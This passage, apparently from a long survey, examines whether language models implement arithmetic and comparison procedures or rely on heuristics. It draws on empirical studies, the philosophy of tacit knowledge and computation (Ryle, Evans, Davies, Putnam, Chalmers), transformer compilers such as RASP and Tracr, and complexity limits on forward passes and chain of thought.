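Bolton and colleagues tested five small open models on 16,991 products, from one digit by one digit up to three digits by four, without tools or written steps. The models got between 25% and 61% right. Qwen3.5-2B, which has 2 billion weights, got about two-thirds of the products of one- and two-digit numbers right, but only 26.5% of those with two three-digit numbers. Small models can still fail when they write out the steps. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) tested numbers of up to 20 digits, and Qwen2.5-1.5B got 0.3% right with a chain of thought on the twelve lengths it had not mastered.

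Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers differed from the true product by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) was still correct 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for random mistakes. A carry that is off by one would make the parity wrong. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. This would fit a model that combines several partial results, such as a rough size and a remainder. However, this error pattern was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma models, and nobody has yet checked the explanation inside the network.

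### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested rival explanations both on a model's behaviour and on its activations. They asked seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, which of two lengths or masses was larger. One correct method uses logarithms to base 10. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the two numbers and $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the sizes of their units. The first quantity is larger whenever this margin is positive:

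$$(\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2)$$

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the difference between the numbers is about 1.96 in base-10 logarithms, and the difference between the units is −2. These add up to a margin of about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. The models did well when the margin was far from zero and worse when it was close to zero. In one test, accuracy was 100% when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other, but only 75% to 79% when it was less than about 1.6 times the other.

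The researchers compared several accounts of what the models might do:

- They convert both quantities to a common scale and then compare them.
- They work from the four raw ingredients, namely the two numbers and the two units.
- They compare the numbers with each other, compare the units with each other, and combine the two results.
- They use surface cues, such as the first digit or the number of digits.

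To measure behaviour, they compared the probabilities each model gave to the two answers. For each account, they then fitted a weighted sum of its quantities to predict how far the model favoured one answer, and scored the predictions on new questions. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

They also tested each account by intervening on the activations. They searched for the parts that best matched the account's quantities, replaced those parts with values from other questions, and checked whether the model gave the answer the account predicted. Suppose the number difference comes from "9 m or 3 m" and the unit difference from "5 cm or 2 m". The sum is 0.48 − 2, which is negative, so the model should now choose the second quantity. Guessing would match half the predictions.

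The results below are for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. "Close questions" are those with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2.

| Account | Behaviour, all questions | Behaviour, close questions | Interventions that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact margin only | 0.69 | 0.02 | – |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.69 | 0.04 | 81% |
| Four raw ingredients | 0.71 | 0.08 | 78% |
| Number and unit differences, exact sizes | 0.71 | 0.06 | 89% |
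| Number and unit differences, direction only | 0.82 | 0.76 | – |

The account based on separate differences predicted behaviour better in both comparisons. On close questions, it was enough to know which number and which unit was larger. Surface cues did much worse there, scoring at most 0.19. When the researchers replaced the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can fit more complicated relations, the common-scale account improved to 0.36 on close questions but still did much worse than the separate-differences account. But for lengths that mixed metric and imperial units, the direction-only version predicted behaviour worse than the exact margin did, though a version with rough sizes did better than both.

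Sasaki and colleagues conclude that a bag of heuristics explains the models better than conversion to a common unit. The behavioural result supports this, because a model that knew only the two directions could not reliably tell 110 cm from 1.2 m. The intervention result favours one set of intermediate values over another, but it doesn't favour heuristics over an exact procedure. The interventions tested the exact sizes of the two differences, which add up to the margin in the formula above, so a system that computed both exactly and added them would never make a mistake. Sasaki and colleagues accept that their methods cannot rule out exact computation, and that a model might contain both heuristics and exact computation.

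A model may also use a different method when it can write out its steps. In sample outputs, a reasoning model of the same family often converted the units explicitly before comparing them.

### When many heuristics match a procedure

Combining partial rules can produce a very capable system. For any finite test that a procedure passes, some collection of partial rules passes it too. Take 36 + 59 again:

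- A number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties is between 80 and 98.
- If the last digits are 6 and 9, the sum ends in 5. That leaves 85 and 95.
- If both last digits are 5 or more, a number in the thirties plus one in the fifties is at least 90. That leaves 95.

None of these rules adds column by column, but a system with enough of them could still answer every two-digit sum correctly. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* argues that language models do arithmetic in roughly this way (see the section on how large models add).

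The argument shows only that a perfect score on a finite test does not establish a general procedure, not that any particular model uses heuristics. A collection of heuristics also has to be small enough to store, so each one must cover many inputs. Otherwise, the collection becomes a lookup table.

Supporters of the procedural view can reply that a heuristic is itself a small procedure. One of the surface patterns Dziri and colleagues list is that the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. But this is always true, and the school method of multiplication finds the last digit in the same way. Sasaki and colleagues count a rule as a heuristic if it gives a wrong answer anywhere in the range of questions under study. By that definition, comparing two quantities by their numbers alone is a heuristic if the units can differ, but an exact method if both quantities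 are always in metres. Yetman likewise holds that a heuristic's robustness depends on the task and environment. If this is right, the two sides disagree about which inputs a model's rules work on and how far the model uses the same parts for different inputs.

The addition rules show that the reply is right that a collection of heuristics and an algorithm do not differ in kind. Whether adding two two-digit numbers requires a carry from the ones column depends on their last digits, which can form 100 pairs. The rules "both are 5 or more" (carry) and "both are 4 or less" (no carry) cover 50 of them. With one more rule for each remaining pair, the collection gives the correct answer about the carry in every case, as column addition does.

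But rules like the one about the thirties and the fifties have to cover every combination of leading digits, which takes 100 rules for two-digit numbers and 10,000 for three-digit numbers. Column addition can handle the longer numbers without any new rules.

A complete lookup table and column addition have the same scope on two-digit sums, so scope alone does not settle the matter either. They differ in how an error spreads. One wrong entry in the table changes one answer, whereas a column adder with the wrong value for 6 + 9 gets 199 sums wrong: 100 with those digits in the ones column and 100 with them in the tens column, minus one because 66 + 99 is counted twice. Researchers can look for this difference in a model by damaging one part and seeing which answers change.

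So the reply does not defeat the heuristics view, because its supporters can restate it as the claim that a model's rules have narrow scope and share little structure. A model can also have one of these properties without the other. In the quantity study, the same parts of the activations steered the answers across many numbers and units, which suggests a good deal of shared structure. But on close questions, the models' answers followed coarse cues that often pointed the wrong way.

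## What it would mean for a model to represent an algorithm

The models that compared 110 cm with 1.2 m represent a procedure for comparing quantities if a procedure only needs shared structure, but not if it must also get the close cases right. On the third view, disputes like this one can't be resolved until both sides say what "represent" and "implement" require. Philosophers studied both concepts long before language models existed, mostly as they apply to brains and speakers, and several of their tests also apply to networks.

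### Rules that a system reads and rules that it only follows

A computer that runs a Python program for column addition stores the program as text, and an interpreter reads it line by line. If someone deletes a line, the computer skips that step. A mechanical adding machine has no stored instructions. When one of its wheels passes 9, a tooth carries the 1 by pushing the next wheel forward one place.

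In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that following a rule cannot always involve consulting it. Suppose that to add correctly you must first consult a rule. Consulting a rule can itself be done well or badly, since you have to pick the right one and apply it to the numbers in front of you. If doing that well always required consulting another rule, you would never get started. At some point you must be able to act without consulting a rule. Likewise, a computer's circuits execute instructions without reading other instructions on how to do so.

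The lack of a readable rule in a model's weights is therefore not evidence that the model hasn't learned a procedure. Ryle's regress also applies when a prompt explains column addition, because the forward passes carry out each line of the explanation without a further rule to follow.

Daniel Dennett's *Styles of Mental Representation* (1983) distinguishes three ways to hold information. A system holds information explicitly if one part stores an item with that meaning and another part can read it. It holds information implicitly if the information follows logically from what it holds explicitly. It holds information tacitly if it is built to behave accordingly, as a pocket calculator is built to do arithmetic without containing a list of arithmetical facts.

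But "built to behave accordingly" could mean very little. Dennett elsewhere reports a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The description fitted the program's play, although no part of the program contained that instruction. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, calls this weak relation conformity and gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. If its answers fit the rule "pointy ears mean cat", they may fit "slitted pupils mean cat" equally well. Quine raised the same difficulty against Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know a grammar. Many sets of rules describe the same behaviour, so describing it correctly isn't enough to make a set of rules the one that guides it.

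### One cause or a hundred

In 1981 Gareth Evans considered a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which form a hundred sentences such as "Harry is bald". One theory of the language lists the meaning of each sentence separately. Another gives the meanings of the twenty words and one principle for combining them. Both assign the same meanings to the sentences, but Evans thought that a speaker could tacitly know one theory and not the other. *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) summarises his proposal as requiring the right theory to match the causal structure of the physical states behind the speaker's dispositions. The evidence comes from how people gain and lose the ability to understand sentences. If a speaker forgets what "bald" means and stops understanding ten sentences at once, a single state was probably involved in understanding all ten.

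The test also works for the hundred sums of two one-digit numbers. Two adders could get every sum right using different methods. One stores all hundred answers. The other stores ten entries, each of which converts a digit into that many strokes. It adds two digits by combining their strokes and counting the total.

A single wrong entry causes more errors in the stroke adder than in the list. If the list has 14 for 6 + 9, only that sum is wrong, and the other 99 stay right. If the stroke adder has only eight strokes for 9, it also gives 14 for 6 + 9, but it gives 11 for 9 + 3 and 16 for 9 + 9 as well, and it gets 19 sums wrong in total. The two also differ in how much they must learn to handle a new digit. If A stands for ten, the list needs 21 new entries and the stroke adder needs one. An adder with separate stroke tables for the first and second numbers would be an intermediate case, in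 which one wrong entry would make ten sums wrong.

Martin Davies (1987) found a case where the test gives the wrong result if we apply it only to losses. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) retells it for Evans's language, and it adapts easily to sums. Suppose the hundred answers are stored in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, and the cells need two nutrients, one flowing along the rows and the other along the columns. If the supply to the "+ 9" column fails, the adder loses ten sums at once, as though it had lost a rule for adding 9. But it never had such a rule, because each cell stored its own answer and the cells in the column shared only a nutrient supply.

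To fix this, Davies also looks at revision. Changing the entry for 9 in the stroke adder changes every sum with a 9 to match, whereas changing one cell in the grid leaves the rest of its column as it was. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* questions whether this is enough, because someone might invent a nutrient story for revision too, and because Davies doesn't fully explain what makes a causal link carry information.

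Davies's case is still a useful warning about networks, because ablation tests what a network loses when a part is removed. Like the supply line, an attention head that only copies a number to the "=" position could be needed for many answers without computing any of them. If a researcher changes one value and many answers shift in the way expected from the new value, that is better evidence of a shared rule.

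Davies thought that neural networks would fail his conditions. He argued that one mechanism can handle all inputs of a kind only if those inputs share a property that engages it, and a network's pattern of activation for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the patterns only need to be similar, and that a transformer's embeddings place words with related meanings close together. As evidence that some models pass, she cites an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then gave matching answers to differently worded prompts, and put the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to the tower.

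Many answers therefore seem to have depended on one stored item, as Evans and Davies require, but that item was a single fact. Arithmetic also needs more than general similarity. If "59" is one token, a rule for numbers that end in 9 must apply to 59 and 29 but not to 58, although 58 is much closer to 59 in size. The embedding would have to encode the last digit separately.

Evans did not regard these shared states as beliefs. Someone who believes a substance is poisonous can use that belief to protect their family, or to get out of an obligation by taking a small dose, whereas a rat that has learned to avoid the substance can only avoid it. A speaker's tacit grammar is closer to the rat's case, because it is used only for speaking and understanding. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that tacit grammar isn't knowledge at all. That may be right, but it is compatible with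 the procedural view, since a model could run a procedure without knowing it in any richer sense. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it did not draw on the method it had actually used.

### Does a model represent the carry?

The Evans-Davies test can show that one internal state is a cause of many answers, but not what that state represents. To determine that, we need to know under what conditions an internal state represents something, such as the carry in 36 + 59.

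Machine-learning researchers often use "represent" loosely. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the word's uses across several fields into three levels: a state may contain information, contain it in a form the system could use, or actually be in use. At the loosest level, nearly every transformer given an addition problem represents the carry. Once attention heads have copied both numbers to the "=" position, the residual stream there determines whether the ones column carries, even if no later layer works it out.

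Yetman asks for more. An internal state *R* of a system represents a feature *z* if it meets four conditions, which Yetman takes to be sufficient together but perhaps not all necessary:

1. Information: *R* carries information about *z*.
2. Exploitability: the system can use that information.
3. Behaviour: using it enables robust behaviour related to *z*.
4. Role: *R* plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

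The information condition uses a standard measure, mutual information:

$$I(R, z) = H(z) - H(z \mid R)$$

Here $H(z)$ is the entropy of *z*, roughly how uncertain its value is, and $H(z \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know *R*. Of the hundred pairs of last digits, 45 produce a carry, so if all pairs are equally likely, the entropy of the carry is 0.99 bits. A state that always matches the carry has all 0.99 bits of information about it. A state that indicates only whether the first number's last digit is 5 or more has 0.19 bits, because 70% of pairs produce a carry when that digit is 5 or more and 20% do when it is less. This second state also satisfies the condition, which requires only more than zero bits, even though it depends on only one of the two digits.

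The other conditions, which concern how the information is used, matter most. Yetman compares a representation to a map of Toronto. The map is exploitable if its owner can use it to find the way, but not if they can only use it to soak up spilled milk. It also carries information about the ink at the printing factory, but it doesn't represent the ink, because the owner does nothing that depends on that information. Similarly, the tens digit that a model writes must be able to depend on its carry state, and must actually depend on it. The behaviour is robust if this still works when small details change, such as the other digits or the spacing of the question.

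*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) restates a shorter list of conditions that Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023. The state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. For example, 36 + 59 has a carry and 36 + 52 does not. Suppose the model is adding 36 + 52, but its carry state has the value it would have for 36 + 59, and the model answers 98 instead of 88. The state has then misrepresented the ones column, which explains the mistake.

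Yetman leaves out misrepresentation because an accurate representation can also lead to reliable failure. Someone who reads a correct map with the compass reversed will get lost every time. An adder that subtracts the carry instead of adding it answers 75 for 36 + 59, even though its carry state is correct. Yetman also objects that Harding's conditions concern one task at a time, whereas a representation should help to explain behaviour across many tasks. A state that handles the carry in bare sums and isn't used in word problems could meet Harding's conditions for bare sums, but Yetman's case for calling it a carry would be weaker.

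It is harder to say what counts as misrepresentation. Suppose a network's carry state switches on for 4 + 5, which has no carry. We could call that an error about the carry. But we could also say that the state correctly represents a different property, "the digits add up to ten or more, or they are 4 and 5", and that the network runs a slightly odd algorithm without error. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that to call this misrepresentation, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm to one that fits the network perfectly.

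Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain it with Jerry Fodor's example of a brain state that is usually caused by dogs but also by a horse in poor light. The problem is to say whether the state represents only dogs, or both dogs and badly lit horses. An influential answer is that a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and that this function can come from learning as well as evolution. Training rewarded the network for correct sums, and later layers use the state as a carry, so on this account the state's response to 4 + 5 is an error. The answer is sensible, but it depends on the network's history and on how the rest of the network uses the state, so a correlation between the state and the carry would not be enough to show that one represents the other.

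### From a feature to a procedure

In column addition, the carry changes from one sum to the next, so a model's state can change with it. The procedure is the same for every sum, and the weights that would contain it are the same for every input. Because the procedure never varies, it has zero entropy and therefore zero mutual information with any activation. If we applied Yetman's and Harding's information conditions directly to the procedure, no activation could represent it, even in a perfect column adder.

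Texts can be about different procedures, and a model might have one state while it reads about column addition and another while it reads about the abacus. Those states would represent the procedures in an ordinary sense, but a model could have them and still be unable to add.

To use an algorithm, a model must have states that represent the algorithm's intermediate values, and it must compute each value from earlier ones as the algorithm prescribes. The conditions for representing a feature don't cover these steps, so a model could represent one of the algorithm's variables without computing it the way the algorithm does. For example, a network might represent the carry accurately and use it correctly, but compute it from a precise estimate of the whole sum, whereas column addition uses the last digits.

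Reusing the same one-digit addition table in every column also matters. A network with separate mechanisms for the ones and the tens could follow the steps of column addition, but damage to how it adds 6 and 9 in one column would not affect how it adds them in the other. By the Evans-Davies test, it has two small adders. Whether this still counts as column addition depends on whether we take the reuse to be part of the algorithm or only a shorter way to write it down.

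A model doesn't represent an algorithm just because its internal states line up with the algorithm's steps. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) warns that such matches are easy to find. The same worry in the philosophy of computation led to the claim that a rock can run any program. Williams argues that a match supports representation only when the system exploits it to succeed at a task.

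### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Under what *Computation in Context* (2024) calls the simple mapping account, a physical system implements a computation if we can pair the system's states with the computation's states so that whenever the computation moves from one state to another, the system moves between the paired states.

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object meets this standard. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the construction using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Outside influences such as radiation keep changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. For a computation that alternates between two states, A and B, we can pair all the rock's states in the odd minutes with A and all its states in the even minutes with B. Under this pairing, the rock goes through ABABABA over the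 seven minutes, as the computation requires.

The same argument works for any computation. We could call the rock's first minute "read 6 and 9", its second "write 5 and carry 1" and its third "add 3, 5 and 1, and write 9", and the rock would have added 36 and 59. John Searle similarly claimed that, on a suitable interpretation, his wall was running the word processor WordStar. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, states their shared conclusion, that almost every physical system implements every finite computation. If that were right, the claim that a language model implements column addition would be true but uninformative.

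Chalmers replies that implementation also depends on what the system would do in other circumstances. Slightly different weather might have sent the rock into a state that the pairing doesn't cover. More importantly, a computation includes steps that a particular run never uses. Column addition also determines what happens for 36 + 52, where the adder writes 8 and carries nothing, but Putnam's pairing for the rock covers only a trace, the sequence of states in a single run.

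Chalmers shows that this requirement is too weak on its own. For computations that take no input, a system meets it if it contains a clock, which reliably steps through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock provides a sequence of states to label as the computation's run, and the other dial settings provide extra sequences to label as states that the run never reached.

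Trivial matches are harder to construct for computations that take input, but a device that records its input still allows them. If we add a dial and a memory of every key press to a device that gives correct sums by any method, each history of key presses puts the device in a different state. We can pair that state with the state column addition would have reached after the same key presses, and the match will hold for every possible input. So the device counts as running column addition, along with every other method that gives the same answers. In Chalmers's example, a machine that always outputs zero counts as one that tests each number for primality and then outputs zero regardless of the result.

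The recorder satisfies the definition because the definition treats each state as a single block. Chalmers therefore requires each state to have parts. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, a state is a list of values, which for our adder might be the current digit, the carry and the digits written so far. A separate physical region must hold each value, and the regions must affect one another as the algorithm prescribes for every combination of values. An adding machine with a carry lever could meet this requirement, but the recorder doesn't, because it has no separate part that we could switch from "carry 1" to "carry 0" without changing anything else.

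Chalmers admits two gaps in his account. The first is that a system could fake any structured computation by copying its entire previous state into each of its parts at every step. No such system could exist in practice, because with three parts it would triple in size at each step and be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times larger after a hundred steps. The second gap is more serious for neural networks. Requiring separate regions may be too strict, because even an ordinary computer with virtual memory moves a value from place to place. Trained networks tend to spread each value over many neurons that also help to encode other values. Geiger and colleagues therefore let researchers redescribe the activations, for example by rotating the axes, before they look for the algorithm's variables. Without a limit on the redescription, Putnam's problem returns (see the section on changing internal values).

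In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) makes a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of a program's run. Chalmers can grant this. Bishop is arguing against the idea that running a program could give something a mind, and it is fair to ask why steps that never happen should affect whether it has one. It is much clearer why such steps matter for arithmetic, because someone who asks whether a model can add wants to know what it would do with other numbers.

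### Three adders and seven definitions

We can compare the definitions by adding a hybrid to the two adders from earlier. The hybrid uses strokes for the digits 0 to 8, has no strokes for 9, and has memorised the 19 sums that contain a 9. All three adders answer every question correctly. The table shows whether each one has the stroke method under different definitions.

| What having the method requires | Hundred stored sums | Hybrid | Stroke adder |
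|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some pairing that fits one run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| States with information about the stroke counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use of the stroke counts | No | For 81 of 100 sums | Yes |
| One cause behind all sums with a 6 | No | For 17 of 19 sums | Yes |
| The method's steps, between separate parts, on every input | No | No | Yes |
| A readable statement of the whole method | No | No | No |

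The three loosest definitions can't distinguish a list from a method, and requiring a readable statement excludes even a device that only follows the method. The real disagreement is among the definitions in between, which classify the hybrid differently. The hybrid has most of the method if we measure how much of the work the strokes do, but it doesn't have the method at all if we require the method's steps on every input.

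Trained networks are probably closer to the hybrid than to either pure case. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, had a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas. Even the network for addition modulo 113 would fail the strictest test, because its neurons followed the trigonometric formulas only approximately. But replacing most neurons' values with the formulas' values did not change the network's accuracy, so it seems unreasonable to deny that it implements the method. It is better to accept an approximate match and report how close it is, which makes the answer a matter of degree for almost any real model.

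The third view is right that the answer often depends on the definition. But once we choose a definition, the answer depends on what happens inside the system, which we can find out by experiment. We also have reasons to prefer some definitions to others. Geiger and colleagues accept a permissive definition of implementation but argue that an algorithm explains little unless it helps to predict behaviour in new cases. For example, if we explain a child's ability to match both shapes and faces by a general procedure for comparing pairs, we should expect the child to match arrows too. If the child can't, the procedure is narrower than we thought.

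The three adders differ in this way, though they give the same answers to the original hundred sums. If we add one new entry to each, ten strokes for the digit A, the stroke adder can do all 21 new sums, the hybrid can do 19, and the list can't do any.

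## Whether a transformer can hold a procedure at all

The stroke adder runs its method step by step, across separate parts, on every input. Before asking whether a trained language model does anything similar, we can ask whether any setting of a transformer's weights could. The most direct way to show that one could is to write the weights down, and researchers have done this for sorting, addition and a general-purpose computer. Others have proved limits on what a single forward pass can compute.

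### A programming language for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. A RASP program works on sequences that have one value per position. It starts with the tokens and with the indices, which number the positions from 0. If each letter of "hey" is one token, these are [h, e, y] and [0, 1, 2]. The program can use three kinds of operation:

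- An element-wise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP layer does. For example, indices + 1 gives [1, 2, 3].
- Select marks, for each position, all the positions that meet some condition, such as holding the same letter. This corresponds to where an attention head attends.
- Aggregate gives each position the average of the values at its marked positions, like the blend that a head collects. If only one position is marked, aggregate copies its value.

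To reverse a string, each position has to fetch the letter at the mirror-image position, which depends on the string's length. The program makes a sequence with a 1 at position 0 and zeros elsewhere, which is [1, 0, 0] for a three-letter string. Every position averages this sequence over the whole string and gets 1/3, and an element-wise operation turns 1/3 into the length, 3. A second element-wise operation computes length − 1 − index, which gives the positions to fetch from, [2, 1, 0].

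Select now compares these numbers with the indices. In the grid below, each row belongs to a receiving position, and a 1 marks the position it fetches from:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Aggregate copies the third letter to the first position, the second to the second and the first to the third, which gives "yeh".

The second select uses the string's length, which the first aggregate computes, so the program needs two layers with one head each. When Weiss and colleagues trained small transformers to reverse strings, those with two layers averaged 99.9% accuracy. With one layer, accuracy fell to 23.1%, or 41.2% when that layer had twice as many heads.

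RASP lets every position attend to every other, whereas a position in a language model can attend only to itself and earlier ones. To reverse "hey", a language model would therefore write "yeh" after it, fetching one letter for each new token. RASP also has no loops that run for as long as the input requires, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

### From a program to weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that generates the weights a RASP program leaves unspecified. The compiler first works out which operations depend on which and lists the values each could produce, which requires a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length. It then turns element-wise operations into MLP layers and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head, and arranges these so that each value is computed before a later operation uses it. Each variable gets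 its own dimensions in the residual stream. MLP layers that operate on symbols act as lookup tables.

One of their programs computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled model, an MLP layer writes a 1 wherever there is an "x", and an attention head then averages these values over the current and earlier positions. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, and we know what each one means. Because the algorithm is already known, researchers can use such models to check whether their methods for studying trained networks identify it correctly.

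Even light training can change how a compiled model works. Lindner and colleagues trained a projection to compress a compiled sorting model's residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained it both to sort correctly and to match the original model's output at every layer. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The original used a separate dimension for each position a token could move to, whereas the compressed model seemed to encode the position as a single number. In Marr's terms, this could be the same algorithm with a different implementation, but a researcher looking for the original encoding would not have found it.

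*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a compiler that also allows loops. It gives every layer the same weights and runs as many layers as the input needs. Its addition program got every sampled sum right for numbers of up to 50 digits, using two more layers than the longer number has digits. The compiler stores only the rules a program needs, rather than a table of every combination of values. For example, the variables in a program that translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions have more than $10^{60}$ possible combinations of values, but the compiled model needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units in its MLP layers.

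An ordinary language model can't add layers for longer inputs. With 96 layers, as in GPT-3, the addition program could handle numbers of up to 94 digits.

### What fits into a fixed number of layers

That ceiling comes from the program, which passes the carry along one column at a time. A different program can find all the carries at once. Whether a column receives a carry depends on the nearest column to its right whose two digits do not sum to 9. If those digits sum to 10 or more, the column receives a carry. If they sum to 8 or less, or if there is no such column, it does not receive one.

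In 2748 + 1256, the digits in the four columns sum to 3, 9, 9 and 14, from left to right. A column receives a carry if the nearest column to its right that doesn't sum to 9 sums to 10 or more. For each of the three columns on the left, that nearest column is the one that sums to 14, so all three receive a carry and the answer is 4004. The rule can be applied to every column at the same time, so longer numbers don't need more rounds of computation.

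Complexity theorists study which problems allow this kind of parallel solution. They describe a computation as a circuit of simple gates, not to be confused with the "circuits" found inside trained models. A threshold gate checks whether the number of its inputs that are on reaches a fixed value. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if circuits of threshold gates can solve it with a depth that stays constant as the input grows and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Addition is one such problem.

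Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming that the number of bits in each internal value grows at most logarithmically with the input's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proves the same limit for transformers with far higher precision than any real model uses. The limit arises because transformers process all positions in parallel, which makes them fast to train but allows only a fixed number of sequential steps.

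Solving systems of linear equations seems to need a number of rounds that grows with the input, and so does checking whether a given grammar can generate a given sentence. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If they're right, no transformer can solve either problem exactly in one forward pass for inputs of every length.

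The theorem is about inputs that grow without limit. It does not rule out a transformer that solves every instance up to some length, and all real models have a maximum input length. It also does not apply to a model that reads back its own output.

### Shortcuts through long computations

Many computations look sequential but have a shallower solution. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied finite automata, which are machines with a fixed set of states. Each new input symbol $\sigma_t$ moves the machine from its last state to the next by a fixed rule $\delta$:

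$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

A light switch, for example, has the states "on" and "off" and the symbols "press" and "leave". Tracking the switch one symbol at a time takes a hundred steps for a hundred symbols. But the final state depends only on whether the number of presses is odd or even. A single transformer layer can work this out, using one attention head to average over all the symbols and get the count, and an MLP to determine whether the count is odd.

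A more general shortcut combines the moves before applying them. Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC, and someone swaps the first two, then the last two, then the first two, then the last two. One swap at a time, the order goes from ABC to BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. We can instead combine each pair of swaps into one move. Swapping the first two and then the last two sends the first cup to the end. Doing that twice sends the first two cups to the end, which turns ABC into CAB. Each round of combining halves the number of moves, so a hundred swaps take seven rounds and a million take twenty.

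Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough. This follows from a theorem that an automaton can be broken down into counters and simple memory cells, much as a whole number can be broken down into primes. Fixed depth is enough to track up to four shuffled cups, but not five, unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth can grow logarithmically.

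These shortcuts are exact, so they are as much algorithms as the step-by-step method is. But a network that combines swaps might never represent the order BAC, just as the modular-addition network doesn't compute a carry.

### Writing out the steps

A chain of thought can take a model beyond the limit on a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show that the gain depends on the number of steps. If the steps grow in proportion to the input, a transformer can recognise any pattern that a finite automaton can, including those with five cups. If they can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. (Both results assume a slight change to how the model rescales its activations.)

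According to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), the number of chain-of-thought steps needed for multiplication and for parity (the light-switch problem) grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. That bound is for an idealised transformer whose heads each attend to a single position. It doesn't apply to the one-layer solution above, which averages over many positions, so these limits depend on which simplified model of attention a proof uses.

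Theorists usually show that transformers can run any algorithm by showing that they can simulate a Turing machine, which has to move along a tape one cell at a time to reach its data. Textbook algorithms assume a Word RAM, a computer that can read or write any memory cell in one step. If a program takes $t$ steps on a Word RAM, a transformer that runs it by simulating a Turing machine can need around $t^2$ tokens.

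*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with far fewer tokens. The model records each change to memory as a new entry in its chain of thought, with the cell's address and new value, and never erases old entries. To read cell 5, one attention head finds the latest entry with that address, and another copies the value. If a program takes $t$ steps and each memory cell holds $w$ bits, the model needs about $t \times w^2$ tokens, or $t \times w$ if the program doesn't multiply or divide. For a program with a million steps and 20-bit cells, that is roughly 400 million tokens, or 20 million without multiplication and division, compared with a trillion for the Turing-machine route (ignoring constant factors). The model can therefore sort and find shortest paths in nearly as few steps as the textbook algorithms.

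The proof covers three variations on the standard transformer. In the first, the width grows slowly with the length of the computation. The second passes vectors as well as tokens between steps, and the third adds a recurrent layer, as some recent models do. It remains open whether a standard transformer of fixed width can match this efficiency, though it can run the same algorithms more slowly.

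### Programs in the prompt

The classic universality theorem, recounted in *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024), establishes that some transformer can compute each computable function, but the transformer may differ from function to function. People who use a language model can usually change only the prompt. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that changing the prompt can be enough within TC⁰ by constructing a transformer that takes a circuit's description and an input, and computes the circuit's output.

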